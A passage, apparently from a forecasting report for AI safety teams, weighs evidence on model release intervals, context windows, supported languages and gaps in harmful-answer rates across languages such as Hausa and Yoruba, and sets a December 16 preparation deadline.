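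The language forecasts rest on less evidence. The range for the number of listed languages comes from only two upgrades. The number stayed the same from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 and rose from eight to 12 between Llama 3.1 and Llama 4. Haiku's Yoruba score improved so quickly in the last generation that it has little room left to rise. The range for harmful answers covers most of the results from recent flagships in widely spoken languages. No comparable result exists for a current flagship in Hausa or Somali, so a safety team has no basis for assuming a difference smaller than 30 points in those languages.

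For safety planning, the most useful of these numbers are the shortest likely release interval, the app's window and the difference in harmful answers between languages. The interval sets the testing deadline, and test conversations should be longer than the app's window. The developer window and the number of listed languages matter less because they change little and don't show how the model behaves. On these figures, a team that wants to compare OpenAI's next flagship with GPT-6.2 Astra should have its baseline results and its Hausa and Yoruba reviewers ready by December 16.
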